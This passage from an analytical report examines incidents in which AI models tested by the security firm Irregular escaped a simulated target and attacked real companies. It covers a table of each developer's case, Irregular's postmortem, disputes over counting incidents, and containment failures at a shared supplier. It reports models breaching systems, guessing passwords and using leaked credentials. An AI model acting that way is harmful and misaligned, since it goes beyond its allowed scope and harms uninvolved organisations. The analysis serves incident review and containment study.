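The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment. A separate group of incidents occurred in tests run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that evaluates models for several AI companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Irregular was Anthropic's partner in the tests that led to its incidents. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* also links the firm to cases involving Meta and OpenAI, the latter unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

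The last case was Google's. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May.

| Company | When the public learned | What its models did in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Entered the systems of three organisations (the company found a fourth incident in August) |
| OpenAI | By early August | Compromised a website that shared its name with the fictional target |
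| Meta | Early August | Breached a company |
| Google | 18 September | Guessed a password at a company with the fictional target's name, and entered two others with credentials found in public repositories |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the supplier's account. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the location of the simulated target on Irregular's own network, but the models had internet access, and in a handful of runs they attacked the real domain instead.

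Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, 10,000 runs would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one incident. Irregular plans to check invented names before each run, improve its monitoring, review more runs by hand and agree the setup of each test more clearly with its customers.

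The company also argues that the public disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagrees, saying in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the attacks by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 separately. Counting them separately is better because each attack harmed different people and may have had further causes of its own.

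The open connection is a stronger candidate for a shared root cause than the matching name, because all the attacks needed it. The matching name cannot have caused all the incidents, since Mythos 5 could have published its malicious package whatever the fictional company was called.

Woodward also notes that Irregular gives three possible explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a domain too obscure for the initial check to find, or someone registering a matching domain after the test was designed. Irregular does not say which one applied. Checking names before every run mainly addresses the third.

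Irregular adds that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the real domain was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. That argument is reasonable for the models' ability but weaker for their willingness, since nine models differed considerably in how often they declined to continue when Anthropic replayed one of these incidents.

### What a shared supplier means for the analysis

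Four companies reported breakouts, but all used the same supplier, Irregular, so these were a common-cause failure of containment rather than four independent failures. Any mistake or repair at Irregular can affect the security of all its customers. A company could reduce that dependence by checking outgoing traffic itself, or by sending a harmless request to test whether the environment is really closed. The incidents are better evidence about the models, since systems from all four developers attacked real targets when the connection was open, though this evidence comes from a narrow set of tests by one firm.

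Irregular was also better placed than any single customer to see the pattern. It told the four companies in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), but each decided for itself when to tell the public. Google had concluded that its incidents did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Until September, public reports identified only three of the four affected companies. Irregular wrote that it had timed its account to follow comments from "all relevant customers". The Record's article about that account names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so Irregular appears to have published it before Google commented.

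The total may still be incomplete. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected, and its own account does not give the number or dates of the incidents. The Record points out that AISI, by contrast, named the models involved in its own incidents, gave the number of cases and said when it had detected them.

The right fix depends on why the connection was open. Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, while OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. If Irregular left the connection on by mistake, it needs a technical check before each run. If it meant to allow internet access and a customer's prompt said otherwise, Irregular and the customer need to agree on the prompt and network settings together. The settings for each run and the messages between Irregular and its customers would show which happened, but none of the companies has published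 these records.
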